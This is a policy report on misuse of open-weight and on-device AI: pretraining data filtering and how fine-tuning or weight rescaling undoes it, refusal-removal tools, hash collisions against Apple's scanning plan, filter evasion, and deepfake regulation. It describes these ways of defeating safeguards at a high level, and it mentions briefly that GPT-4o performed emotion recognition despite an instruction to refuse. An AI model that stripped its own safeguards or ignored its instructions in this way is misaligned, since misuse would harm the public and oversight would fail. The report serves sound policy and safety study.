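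### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer can still try to limit the dangerous knowledge it contains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all the text and others on a version without documents related to biological weapons.

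The filter worked in two steps. Software first searched for words from a list of technical terms and kept any document with fewer than two, which cleared more than 90% of the documents with little computation. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it labeled dangerous. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

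O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then trained the models further on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier protections, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

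That attack was still small beside the original training:

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

A well-funded group could use far more text if it could find it. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. Filtering therefore makes a model a poor source of dangerous knowledge, but the model can still help someone who already has the right documents.

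Later tests give mixed results. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers rescaled some weights of a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its answers. After 293 training steps, the rescaled model had relearned about as much as the unfiltered one (69.3% accuracy against 68.9%), while the filtered model without rescaling reached 58.5%. Some of the original resistance may therefore come from how the weights were arranged rather than from the missing knowledge. The result applies to short attacks and gives little evidence of how the models would compare after 10,000 steps.

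Filtering did worse in models that work with proteins instead of language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that further training reversed the effects of filtering with relatively few resources. The researchers considered this risky enough to withhold their models, data and training code, and they recommend controlling access to such models and the data.

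*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to strengthen filtering by also training against the unwanted subject. The method alternates normal training steps, which make the model better at predicting the filtered text, with steps that make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, in this case medical research as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. To bring a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also removes some of the knowledge that the developer wants to keep, though this tradeoff improved as models grew. It remains to be seen whether the result holds for much larger models.

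*Tamper-resistant training* starts from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. In one method, the developer disturbs the model's internal numbers to provoke harmful answers, as an attacker might, and trains it to stay safe anyway. Another method, *circuit breaking*, trains the model so that a harmful request scrambles its internal numbers, which keeps it from producing a coherent answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking complements filtering because it can disrupt the answer even when the dangerous facts are in the prompt. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the facts.

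### Why filtering does less about voices and sexual images

Filtering works best when the attacker lacks the material that the developer removed. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous appears in relatively few documents, and a model is unlikely to work it out from unrelated text. An attacker who wants to restore it must first find suitable documents. Filtering out this knowledge can also make the model less useful for developing vaccines. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer of a closed model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users an unfiltered one.

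Voice cloning doesn't depend on rare knowledge that a developer could remove. A speech model learns how voices vary from thousands of speakers, and can then imitate a new voice from a short recording. The attacker supplies the recording of the victim, whose voice was probably never in the training data. A developer could train on only a few voices, but the model would then be less useful for ordinary purposes, such as restoring a voice lost to illness.

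Filtering training data has a similar problem with sexual images. Experiments by Creţu and colleagues suggest that models can combine ordinary pictures of people with what they have learned about nudity. A developer could remove all nudity, which would also remove much medical and artistic material, but offenders easily find suitable pictures and already retrain image models at home. For these harms, filtering mainly stops people who don't modify the model they downloaded.

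### The case for open weights and the case against

Supporters of open weights first point to privacy. Someone who asks about an illness, an abusive partner or a confidential document may not want a company to keep the conversation for 30 days. If the model runs on their own computer, they control any record it keeps and can use it without a connection. The closed models on phones offer much of this too, but only an open-weight model lets the user choose the version and keep it. OpenAI's subscribers lost GPT-4o when the company retired it, but someone who has downloaded Gemma 4 can keep using it even if its developer withdraws it.

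Open weights also let outsiders check what developers tell them. Harwath and colleagues could find the layers where Gemma 4 12B turns sound into words, and Kaya could compare models before and after compression, because they had the models' weights. Outsiders can't easily do this with Google's and Apple's closed phone models. O'Brien and colleagues, who work on preventing misuse, published their own models so others could study what filtering does.

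Restricting models also raises a concern about power. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, told NPR that very few companies decide what AI may discuss. He thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently. People can share this worry without wanting every refusal removed, since open weights also let a hospital, a small country or a competitor adapt a model without a large company's permission.

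Finally, supporters argue that each new model adds little danger. The relevant comparison is

added risk = harm with the new model − harm with the tools people already have

Someone who can already use a search engine, photo-editing software and last year's open-weight models gains much less from a new open-weight model than its most harmful answers suggest. Withholding the new model would not remove the older ones, and people who know how to jailbreak hosted models can get harmful answers from those too.

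Opponents reply that small additions accumulate. Suppose each of ten releases makes 5% more attacks succeed than the one before. Every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as minor, but together they raise the number of successful attacks by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

Their main objection is that release is permanent. A developer that keeps a model closed by mistake can still publish it later, but it cannot take back a model it has published, as the VibeVoice case showed. It also cannot repair a safeguard that turns out to be weak, because people who want to exploit the weakness will keep the old version. This favors releasing a powerful model in stages, first as a hosted service and openly only after months of use have revealed its problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists staged release, realistic tests of tampering, and ways to monitor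 models after release among the unsolved research problems.

The lack of logs makes the added risk hard to measure. A provider that finds a fraud ring using its model can count and report the ring's requests, but nobody receives that information when the model runs on a criminal's laptop. Much of the evidence on altered language models is therefore anecdotal, such as a claim by someone in a pro-ISIS chat room to have used one to research explosives. The small number of confirmed cases could mean that the models add little harm or that investigators rarely learn which software an offender used.

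### How much harm small models add, and how fast they catch up

Small models are already good enough to cause some harms. A voice model with a few billion weights can imitate a relative's voice, and image models on home computers produce much of the abuse material that hotlines find on offenders' forums. Progress in the largest models hardly affects these harms, and keeping the next large model closed would hardly reduce them. But success with biological weapons and advanced computer attacks depends on knowledge and planning, at which large models are much better, so the important question there is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

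Estimates put the lag at less than a year. O'Brien and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found six to twelve months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives less than one year, according to NPR. A ranking in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* suggests a narrow gap in everyday use. On 19 June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, with a rating of 1508. The best open-weight model, GLM 5.1, had 1475. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the leader's expected share of wins is

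1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−33 ÷ 400)) ≈ 55%

But people on that site mostly judge ordinary answers, so they may rate two models equally even when only one can find a flaw in a bank's software.

GLM 5.1 has 744 billion weights, far too many for a phone, so there is also a lag between large models and those small enough to run on one. Gemma 4 E2B roughly matched Google's much larger Gemma 3 27B from the year before, but it was still far behind the largest Gemma 4 model in subjects where expert knowledge matters most. The largest model correctly answered 84.3% of a set of graduate-level science questions, nearly twice E2B's share.

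However, a serious attacker can run a large open-weight model on rented servers instead of a phone. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

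Both sides of the debate over open-weight models can cite this report. It shows that these models can add to harm by letting attackers try more often at lower cost, even without giving them any new ability. It also shows that attackers gain access to hosted models, and it does not separate the damage done with each kind. A ban on new open-weight releases would still have left attackers with the resold accounts and the existing open models.

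The lag gives defenders some time. In May 2026, the leading closed models were becoming good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. Security researchers told NPR that month that companies with access to the best closed models could use them to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. If the lag stays under a year, open-weight models will have similar skills by spring 2027, and organisations that have not repaired their systems by then will face attackers using models that no provider can cut off.

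## Should the phone itself check content?

A model on a phone is hard for its maker to supervise, but it can examine content that never reaches a server. Apple and Google already use such models to look for nude images and fraudulent calls, and some governments want phones to do more. When a phone finds something, it can warn its user, block the content or report it to somebody else. The choice matters a lot because a mistaken report can do far more harm than a mistaken warning, such as by leading to a police investigation.

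### Warnings about nude images

Apple's Communication Safety checks photos and videos that a child receives or tries to send. It covers Messages, FaceTime calls, shared albums, transfers between nearby devices and some other companies' apps. When the model detects nudity, the phone blurs the picture, shows a warning and suggests ways to get help. Older children can still view or send the picture. If the parents have set a passcode, a child under 13 needs a parent to enter it before viewing. Since iOS 27, the feature also detects gore and violence.

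The feature is on by default for users under 18, and parents can turn it off. Apple says it receives neither the pictures nor any sign that the phone detected one, unless a child chooses to report the sender. In that case the picture goes to Apple for review, and Apple may pass it to the police. Adults can switch on a similar feature for themselves.

Android phones have a similar feature in the Google Messages app. It is on by default for under-18s. Parents control it on supervised accounts, other teenagers can turn it off, and adults have to turn it on. A system service called SafetyCore checks the images and sends neither the images nor its results to Google. Google acknowledges that the software sometimes misses nudity or flags harmless images. Neither company gives an error rate in its description.

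### Scam detection during calls

Google's Scam Detection analyses what people say during a phone call and warns the user if the conversation resembles a scam. Gemini Nano does this on the Pixel 9 and later phones, and smaller models do it on older ones. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature is off by default, and the phone does not store or send any audio or transcript. Users can turn it off for a single call.

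According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the feature checks only calls the phone has already identified as possible scams and never checks calls with the user's contacts. This protects most private conversations, but a criminal who fakes both a relative's voice and phone number might avoid the check.

South Korea has gone further. The Asia Business Daily reports that Samsung and the country's three mobile carriers offer scam detection that runs on the phone. Samsung trained its model on about 30,000 items of voice-phishing data from the police and the national forensic service. The carrier LG Uplus also checks for synthetic voices and reports 95% accuracy, according to GSMA's *Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025).

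KT, another carrier, says its accuracy rose from 90.3% in early 2025 to 97.2% at the end of the year (Star News Korea, 2026). The 90.3% figure came from 1,528 cases that KT could verify, Commsrisk reports, so about 148 of those verdicts were wrong. KT admitted some of these were false alarms. As with NVIDIA's video detector, an accuracy figure means little without the false-alarm rate, especially for a service that handled 46.8 million calls in 2025.

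Some people object even to a feature that only warns the user. When Google announced plans for one in 2024, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, called them "incredibly dangerous". Whittaker argued that the same software could detect other subjects, such as a request for an abortion.

### Apple's 2021 plan

In August 2021 Apple proposed using iPhones to help it report users who stored known CSAM. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* presented the plan as a way to give police useful information while protecting privacy. The plan applied only to photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage.

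The phone would have calculated a perceptual hash of each photo and compared it with a list of hashes from child protection organisations. Encryption would have hidden the list from the user and the result from the phone. The phone would then have uploaded each photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a small copy of the picture. Apple could have opened the vouchers for matching photos only once an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then have looked at the copies and, if they showed abuse, closed the account and reported it to NCMEC.

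The encryption itself enforced the limit of 30. Each matching voucher contained one share of a secret key. Just as it takes two points to determine a straight line, it took 30 shares to determine the curve that contained the key, and 29 shares revealed nothing about the key.

Apple chose the limit to make false accusations extremely rare. It assumed that the software would wrongly match one photo in a million, so for a user with 100,000 photos,

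expected false matches = 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1

Reaching 30 matches by chance would be almost impossible if the errors were independent. Apple estimated the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. But that calculation did not cover deliberate attacks. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the hashing software from existing iPhones and produced unrelated pictures with matching hashes. Apple replied that a second, secret hash on its servers would catch such fakes before anyone reviewed them.

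The broader objection was that the system could search for anything on its list. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan, warning that governments would demand that it add other material to the list, such as political images. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and 12 other security researchers argued that users could not prevent this. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only hashes supplied by organisations in at least two countries.

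Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it defended that decision with much the same argument its critics had made, that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance.

The same 2021 announcement included the nudity warnings. As first planned, they would have let parents choose to be notified when a child under 13 viewed or sent a sexual image, according to TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024). Critics feared that the notifications would endanger children with abusive parents, particularly gay and transgender children. Apple removed the notifications before release and kept the warnings, which have drawn far less opposition.

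### Britain's plan to block nude images

The British government wants children's devices to block nude images, not just warn about them. In June 2026 it gave Apple and Google three months to make it impossible for children to take, share or view such images. The Home Office's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* says that Apple's existing checks do not cover the camera, search functions or other companies' messaging services.

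Both companies offered improvements, but in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* on 8 September, the culture secretary judged them insufficient and promised legislation. She left open the possibility of dropping the legislation if the companies acted first. According to the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, the filters would be on by default and cover the camera and all apps, and only adults who had proved their age could take, view or send nude images.

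Existing tools check a picture after someone has taken it, so preventing children from taking nude pictures requires a new kind of check in the camera. Nandy gave no date for the bill and had not decided which devices it would cover, according to The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026).

Shabana Mahmood (2026), then home secretary, promised that the system would involve "no data collection, no monitoring and no reporting". The campaign group Big Brother Watch nevertheless criticised the plan for combining digital identity checks with surveillance software. Even if no picture leaves the phone, blocking images for children also affects adults' privacy, because adults have to give someone evidence of their age to remove the filter.

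### The EU's dispute over private messages

The dispute in the European Union is about reporting. Temporary rules from 2021 exempted messaging companies from part of EU privacy law so that they could scan private messages for child abuse and report what they found. In 2022 the European Commission proposed permanent rules under which authorities could order companies to scan even messages with *end-to-end encryption*, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can read. The usual proposal for complying is *client-side scanning*, in which software on the user's device checks a message before encrypting it.

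The European Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages in 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, then chair of the Council of member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning from the draft law because governments could not agree on it, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*.

The temporary rules expired in April 2026. In July, members of the Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject their renewal, but fell short of the absolute majority of 361 needed for rejection, according to International Business Times UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension*. The renewed rules last until 3 April 2028 and exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that the words "will be" also exclude client-side scanning.

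Negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent rules as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). They still disagree about unencrypted ones. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that the Council wants to let companies scan all users' messages voluntarily, while the Parliament wants compulsory scanning of suspects' messages only. The Parliament also insists on a judge's approval, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026.

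### What local processing does not guarantee

Chung and Badhe (2026) point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that keeping the analysis on the phone, which supporters of device checks often emphasise, does not determine which data the software combines, how long it keeps the results or who can see them. For example, an assistant that runs entirely on the phone could draft an email to colleagues after a meeting and reveal someone's medical leave, which it found in the user's personal mail.

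Deleting the original information may not be enough, because one note can leave behind a summary, an embedding, an inferred fact and a log entry. These traces can endanger someone who shares a phone with an abusive partner, or a journalist whom the authorities force to unlock a phone.

Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, scored the public documentation of four systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft on a scale from 0 to 3. All four scored 1 for limiting the data they use for each task, because their documents describe only broad limits. For all four, the documents gave too little detail to score how the system controls and discloses transfers to other tools or servers. Chung and Badhe tested no devices, so the scores reflect published evidence, not actual leaks. They also warn that an update can change what a system collects or where it sends data, even if the model still runs locally.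 After an update, a phone that previously only warned its user could start reporting to someone else.

Outsiders would have a lot of software to inspect. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) counted 320 model files on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. These models filter text messages, rank contacts and analyse photos, among other tasks. Some come with the operating system and others are downloaded separately, so inspectors cannot tell from one version of iOS which models a phone will run later.

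The researchers also found weaknesses in how the phone protects these models. The phone verifies its system files as a whole when it starts, but they saw no check of individual models when it loads them. Changing 16 bytes in one model reversed its answers to seven of eight test inputs. This required a *jailbroken* phone, one on which the user has removed Apple's restrictions, so an ordinary app could not do it, but a skilled user could tamper with a filter this way.

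A model that runs on the phone can still be inaccurate. Apple's text-message filters labelled eight or nine of ten phishing messages as ordinary "transactional" ones. Inserting invisible characters into messages changed 13 of 20 classifications by one of the filters. These are tiny tests of a filter that seems to be designed to catch advertising, so they don't measure how well nudity or call warnings work. Still, they show why a device check needs published error rates and tests against deliberate evasion.

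### What device checks can offer

Checks on the phone can protect people who use encrypted messaging. The messaging company can't see a nude picture sent to a child, but the child's phone can still blur it. Opponents argue that encryption should keep a conversation between the people in it, and that a phone that reports messages adds another recipient. That is a strong objection to reporting, but it doesn't apply to a warning that only the user sees.

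Device checks can also act before harm occurs. Blackmail of children often starts when someone persuades a child to send a nude picture, and no hash list contains a picture the child has just taken. Report Remove, the British service for children, received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025, according to the UK government. The National Crime Agency supports blocking because it could prevent some of the most serious abuse.

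A frightened child may ignore a warning if a blackmailer is pressing them to continue. Blocking would do more in that case, but it could also stop a teenager from photographing a rash for a doctor. A warning that offers help and a short delay is less intrusive than blocking, though neither Apple nor Google says in its description how often children heed one.

Finally, checking pictures on the phone doesn't require uploading them, so it doesn't create a central collection of private pictures for someone to steal or misuse. Reporting flagged pictures to a company reduces this advantage, because the company has to receive them before its staff can review them.

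### Why reporting raises the hardest objections

The table shows how each of the main objections applies to warning, blocking and reporting.

| Objection | Warning the user | Blocking | Reporting to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check expands to other content | The user sees the new warnings | The phone censors lawful material, but the user can notice | The user may never find out |
| The model makes mistakes | The phone blurs a harmless picture | The user can't take or send a harmless picture | Strangers view private pictures, and police may investigate an innocent person |
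| Governments apply pressure | They gain little | They can suppress material | They can identify people who have it |
| Some people run their own software | Little effect, since most users have no reason to avoid a warning | A child may find an unfiltered device | Determined offenders can avoid the check |

Supporters of reporting answer the first objection with technical limits, such as Apple's rule about organisations in two countries. Outside auditors could also check the list. But a company's promise to refuse every government demand is hard to rely on, because the company controls the software and has to obey the law where it operates. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain, after reports that the government had secretly demanded access to encrypted data.

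Errors also matter more as the number of users grows. Suppose a million children each send or receive ten pictures a day, and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand:

1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000 false alarms a day

Those errors would cause 10,000 unnecessary blurs if the phone shows warnings, but with automatic reporting, a company's reviewers could receive 10,000 private pictures of children every day. A threshold like Apple's reduces errors when the software is looking for a collection of known images. It would be less useful for new pictures, because 30 photos from one day at the beach might all trigger the same mistake. It also wouldn't protect a child about to send a first nude picture.

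Reporting can miss people who control their own software. Someone who generates abuse images with an open-weight model on a home computer can keep them off any phone that would check them. Supporters reply, correctly, that many offenders are careless and that catching some of them is worthwhile. But the system would also examine many innocent people's pictures while missing the most careful offenders. A warning on a child's phone doesn't depend on the offender's choice of software, because the phone checks the picture when the child receives it or is about to send it.

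## What do laws require of developers, platforms and device makers?

Apple and Google introduced their nudity warnings voluntarily. Most legal duties for generated media apply to companies that offer a generator to the public or run sites where people post. Someone who runs an altered model at home may not deal with any such company until they post the result, and many of the rules have no effect before then.

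The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, distinguishes a *model* (essentially the weights) from a *system* (a product people can use, such as a chatbot or an image app). A *provider* develops a system and offers it under its own name, and a *deployer* uses one professionally.

### Developers of models

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark generated text, sound, images and video so that software can recognise them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this duty also applies to open-source systems. A developer who publishes only a model, without building it into a system, has no such duty, though the Commission encourages them to add marking. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of a voluntary code suggested using training to build marks into open weights.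 However, researchers have removed such marks from an image model by training it further.

Developers have separate duties if their model is "general-purpose". Commission guidance from 2025 uses a rough threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, for models that can generate language, images or video. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, so one with 2 billion weights reaches the threshold after

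10²³ ÷ (6 × 2 billion) ≈ 8.3 trillion tokens

Some small models train on more than that. Their developers must publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, even if the weights are open. An open-source licence exempts them from writing technical documentation for regulators. The heaviest duties, such as assessing risks to society as a whole, normally start at 10²⁵ operations, and the same small model would need over 800 trillion tokens to reach that.

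Under the same guidance, someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals for less than $200 uses far less computation than that.

| Duty under the AI Act | Small open-weight model published alone | App or service built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data summary and copyright policy | Yes, if it is general-purpose | No, unless the app maker also developed the model |
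| Technical documentation of the model | No, with an open-source licence | No, unless the app maker also developed the model |
| Assessment of systemic risks | No, at this size | No, at this size |
| Marking of generated media | No | Yes, even if the app is open-source |
| Ban on systems that make nonconsensual nudes or CSAM | Probably not, because the ban names systems | Yes, even if the app is open-source |

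### Makers of apps and services

The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December, so both must now comply. Ordinary editing aids are exempt if they do not substantially change the material. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

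The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission found that no single marking technique meets the Act's standards, so companies have to combine methods such as signed records and watermarks. The final code of practice, published in June, describes how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but the marking duty applies whether or not a company signs. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Its list does not include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok.

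Article 50 also covers assistants that talk. People must be told that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. Under the guidelines, an agent that makes a booking or writes to someone should also disclose whom it is acting for. The Act prohibits most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. In tests, GPT-4o often performed emotion recognition despite an instruction to refuse.

A ban on "nudification" systems took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers CSAM and realistic images, video and sound that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks the law if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant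 technical modification" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

For open-source apps, much depends on what counts as a significant modification. Changing one line in a settings file to switch off a filter probably does not count. Retraining the model might, but automated tools now let people without expertise do that. The regulation's preamble says that the corrections a provider must make after misuse should be reasonable given how it released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. A provider that cannot recall its software may therefore have to do less than one that hosts it. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

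California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2026 to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. A company that licenses its generator must require licensees to keep the disclosure, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. Revocation can stop a business customer but not someone running a copy on a home computer.

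China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require labels that people can notice and labels in the file's metadata. A service may omit the noticeable label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, but it must keep a record for at least six months. India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require generation services to label realistic synthetic media, attach lasting metadata where feasible, and take technical measures against the creation of CSAM and nonconsensual intimate images. These duties also depend on there being a service that can carry them out.

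### App stores, download sites and device makers

App stores and download sites can restrict tools whose makers are anonymous or abroad. In China, app stores must ask whether a new app generates media and check its labelling. In the EU, stores have duties under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services. On the day the nudification ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps. These requests were not findings that the companies had broken the law.

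From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit websites that offer generators for download from knowingly supplying any that do not add the required disclosures. This is one of the few rules aimed directly at the distribution of open weights. It could make noncompliant generators harder to find on large sites, though it may be disputed whether a site hosting thousands of altered copies supplied one "knowingly". The rule would probably not affect files shared through forums or between individuals.

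Device makers have few duties so far. Under the AI Act, a phone maker that ships its own image generator is a provider and must mark the output, even if the model runs entirely on the phone. California will require cameras, phones and recorders first produced for sale there from 2028 to offer signed or otherwise hidden provenance data, switched on by default where technically feasible. The data will identify the device and the time of recording. This helps show that genuine recordings are genuine, but does not restrict generators. Britain's plan to make phones block nude images is not yet law.

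### Platforms

A social network that only carries other people's deepfakes is neither the provider nor the deployer of the AI systems that made them under the AI Act. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to. Most of platforms' duties come from other laws.

| Place | Labelling generated media | Removing intimate images |
|---|---|---|
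| EU | Encouraged; the largest platforms may need to do it to reduce risks | Promptly after notice of illegal material |
| US federal law | No general duty | Within 48 hours of a valid request |
| California | Large platforms must show provenance data from 2027 | The federal deadline applies |
| China | Platforms must check metadata and label posts | Platforms must act against illegal material |
| India | Large platforms must ask users to declare synthetic media and check the answer | Within two hours of the victim's complaint |
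| UK | No general duty | Swiftly, once the platform knows of illegal material |

China's rules require platforms to label a file according to the evidence that it was generated. If the metadata identifies the file as generated, the platform labels it as generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that the file was generated, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If the platform finds only other traces of generation, it labels the file as suspected. These three labels are more informative than a single one, although the last depends on detectors that often make mistakes.

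The US Take It Down Act requires covered platforms to remove an intimate image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, with penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The requirement covers both real and generated images, so victims do not have to prove which kind an image is. Because the Act refers to known identical copies, victims may have to report cropped or edited versions separately.

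Civil liberties groups object that people could use the procedure to remove lawful pictures. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but leaving an unlawful image online can be expensive. A cautious platform therefore has reason to remove doubtful material without much investigation. However, every hour of delay lets more people copy an image, and an appeal would leave it online longer.

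The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. It had already sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The FTC then sent letters warning 12 nudify companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for removal requests. It did not accuse them of breaking the law by making nudes, because the Act regulates publication and removal, not the tools that generate the images.

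### People who make and post deepfakes

The AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for satire and art. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a politician's speech must therefore tell viewers that it is artificial. But the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, and the Commission's examples include individuals who post deepfakes on social media. The same exemption applies to the ban on using AI to make nonconsensual nudes. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise posting sexual deepfakes likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply, and until then whether such posts are a crime depends on existing national law.

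Since May 2025, the Take It Down Act has made it a crime in the United States to "knowingly publish" nonconsensual intimate images, real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). A synthetic image counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The Act does not criminalise making such an image of an adult without publishing it or threatening to publish it.

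Britain criminalises more steps in the process. Since January 2024, it has been an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate deepfake of an adult without their consent. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence to make one or ask someone else to do so without that consent. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a further offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years, although many of the Act's provisions apply only once ministers bring them into force. The offence is aimed at files such as the small LoRA models that offenders trained on pictures of Olivia. It does not cover a general image model merely because someone could misuse it.

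### One deepfake, step by step

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight image model, and a stranger removes its safeguards and uploads the altered copy. A user downloads it, uses it on a home computer to make a realistic nude image of an adult former colleague, and posts the image on a social network. The table shows the main duties and offences at each step.

| Step | EU | US federal law | England and Wales |
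|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | No marking duty; the nudification ban probably does not apply | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| The stranger uploads the altered weights | Probably none, unless the upload is a usable system | No specific duty | No specific duty, unless the tool is designed for CSAM |
| The user makes the picture | The AI Act exempts personal use; national law varies | Not an offence under the Take It Down Act | An offence |
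| The user posts it | National law varies until June 2027 | An offence, if it meets the Act's tests | An offence |
| The victim reports it | The platform must act promptly | The platform must remove it within 48 hours | The platform must remove it swiftly |

Nobody in the EU column has to mark the picture, because the developer published only a model, the user acted privately, and the platform did not generate anything. If the user had posted it in China, or on a large platform in India, they would have had to declare it synthetic, but someone committing a crime is unlikely to do so.

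If the user had paid a hosted nudify service instead, the EU ban would apply to that service as a provider, and regulators could fine it or press app stores to remove it. The law would also treat the user's own conduct differently if the victim were a child. British law prohibits making such a picture even if nobody shares it, US federal law covers altered images of an identifiable child, and EU law requires member states to punish the production of CSAM. Police would still have to find out about a picture that never left the computer.

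### What happened after Grok

Grok was a much easier case for regulators, because one company ran the model and a related one ran the platform. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing sexualized deepfakes. The European Commission had already ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Later in January, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act.

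Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before changing its service, kept people from seeing illegal images, and removed those images quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block a site. By mid-October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued a provisional decision.

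The British law also had a gap for some chatbots. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), it treats a generated picture on X like any other user's post, but a chatbot can fall outside the law if it talks only to its user, does not search several websites or databases and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app and website. Regulators have sometimes enforced other duties instead, and Mondaq reports that Ofcom fined a nudification site for weak age checks.

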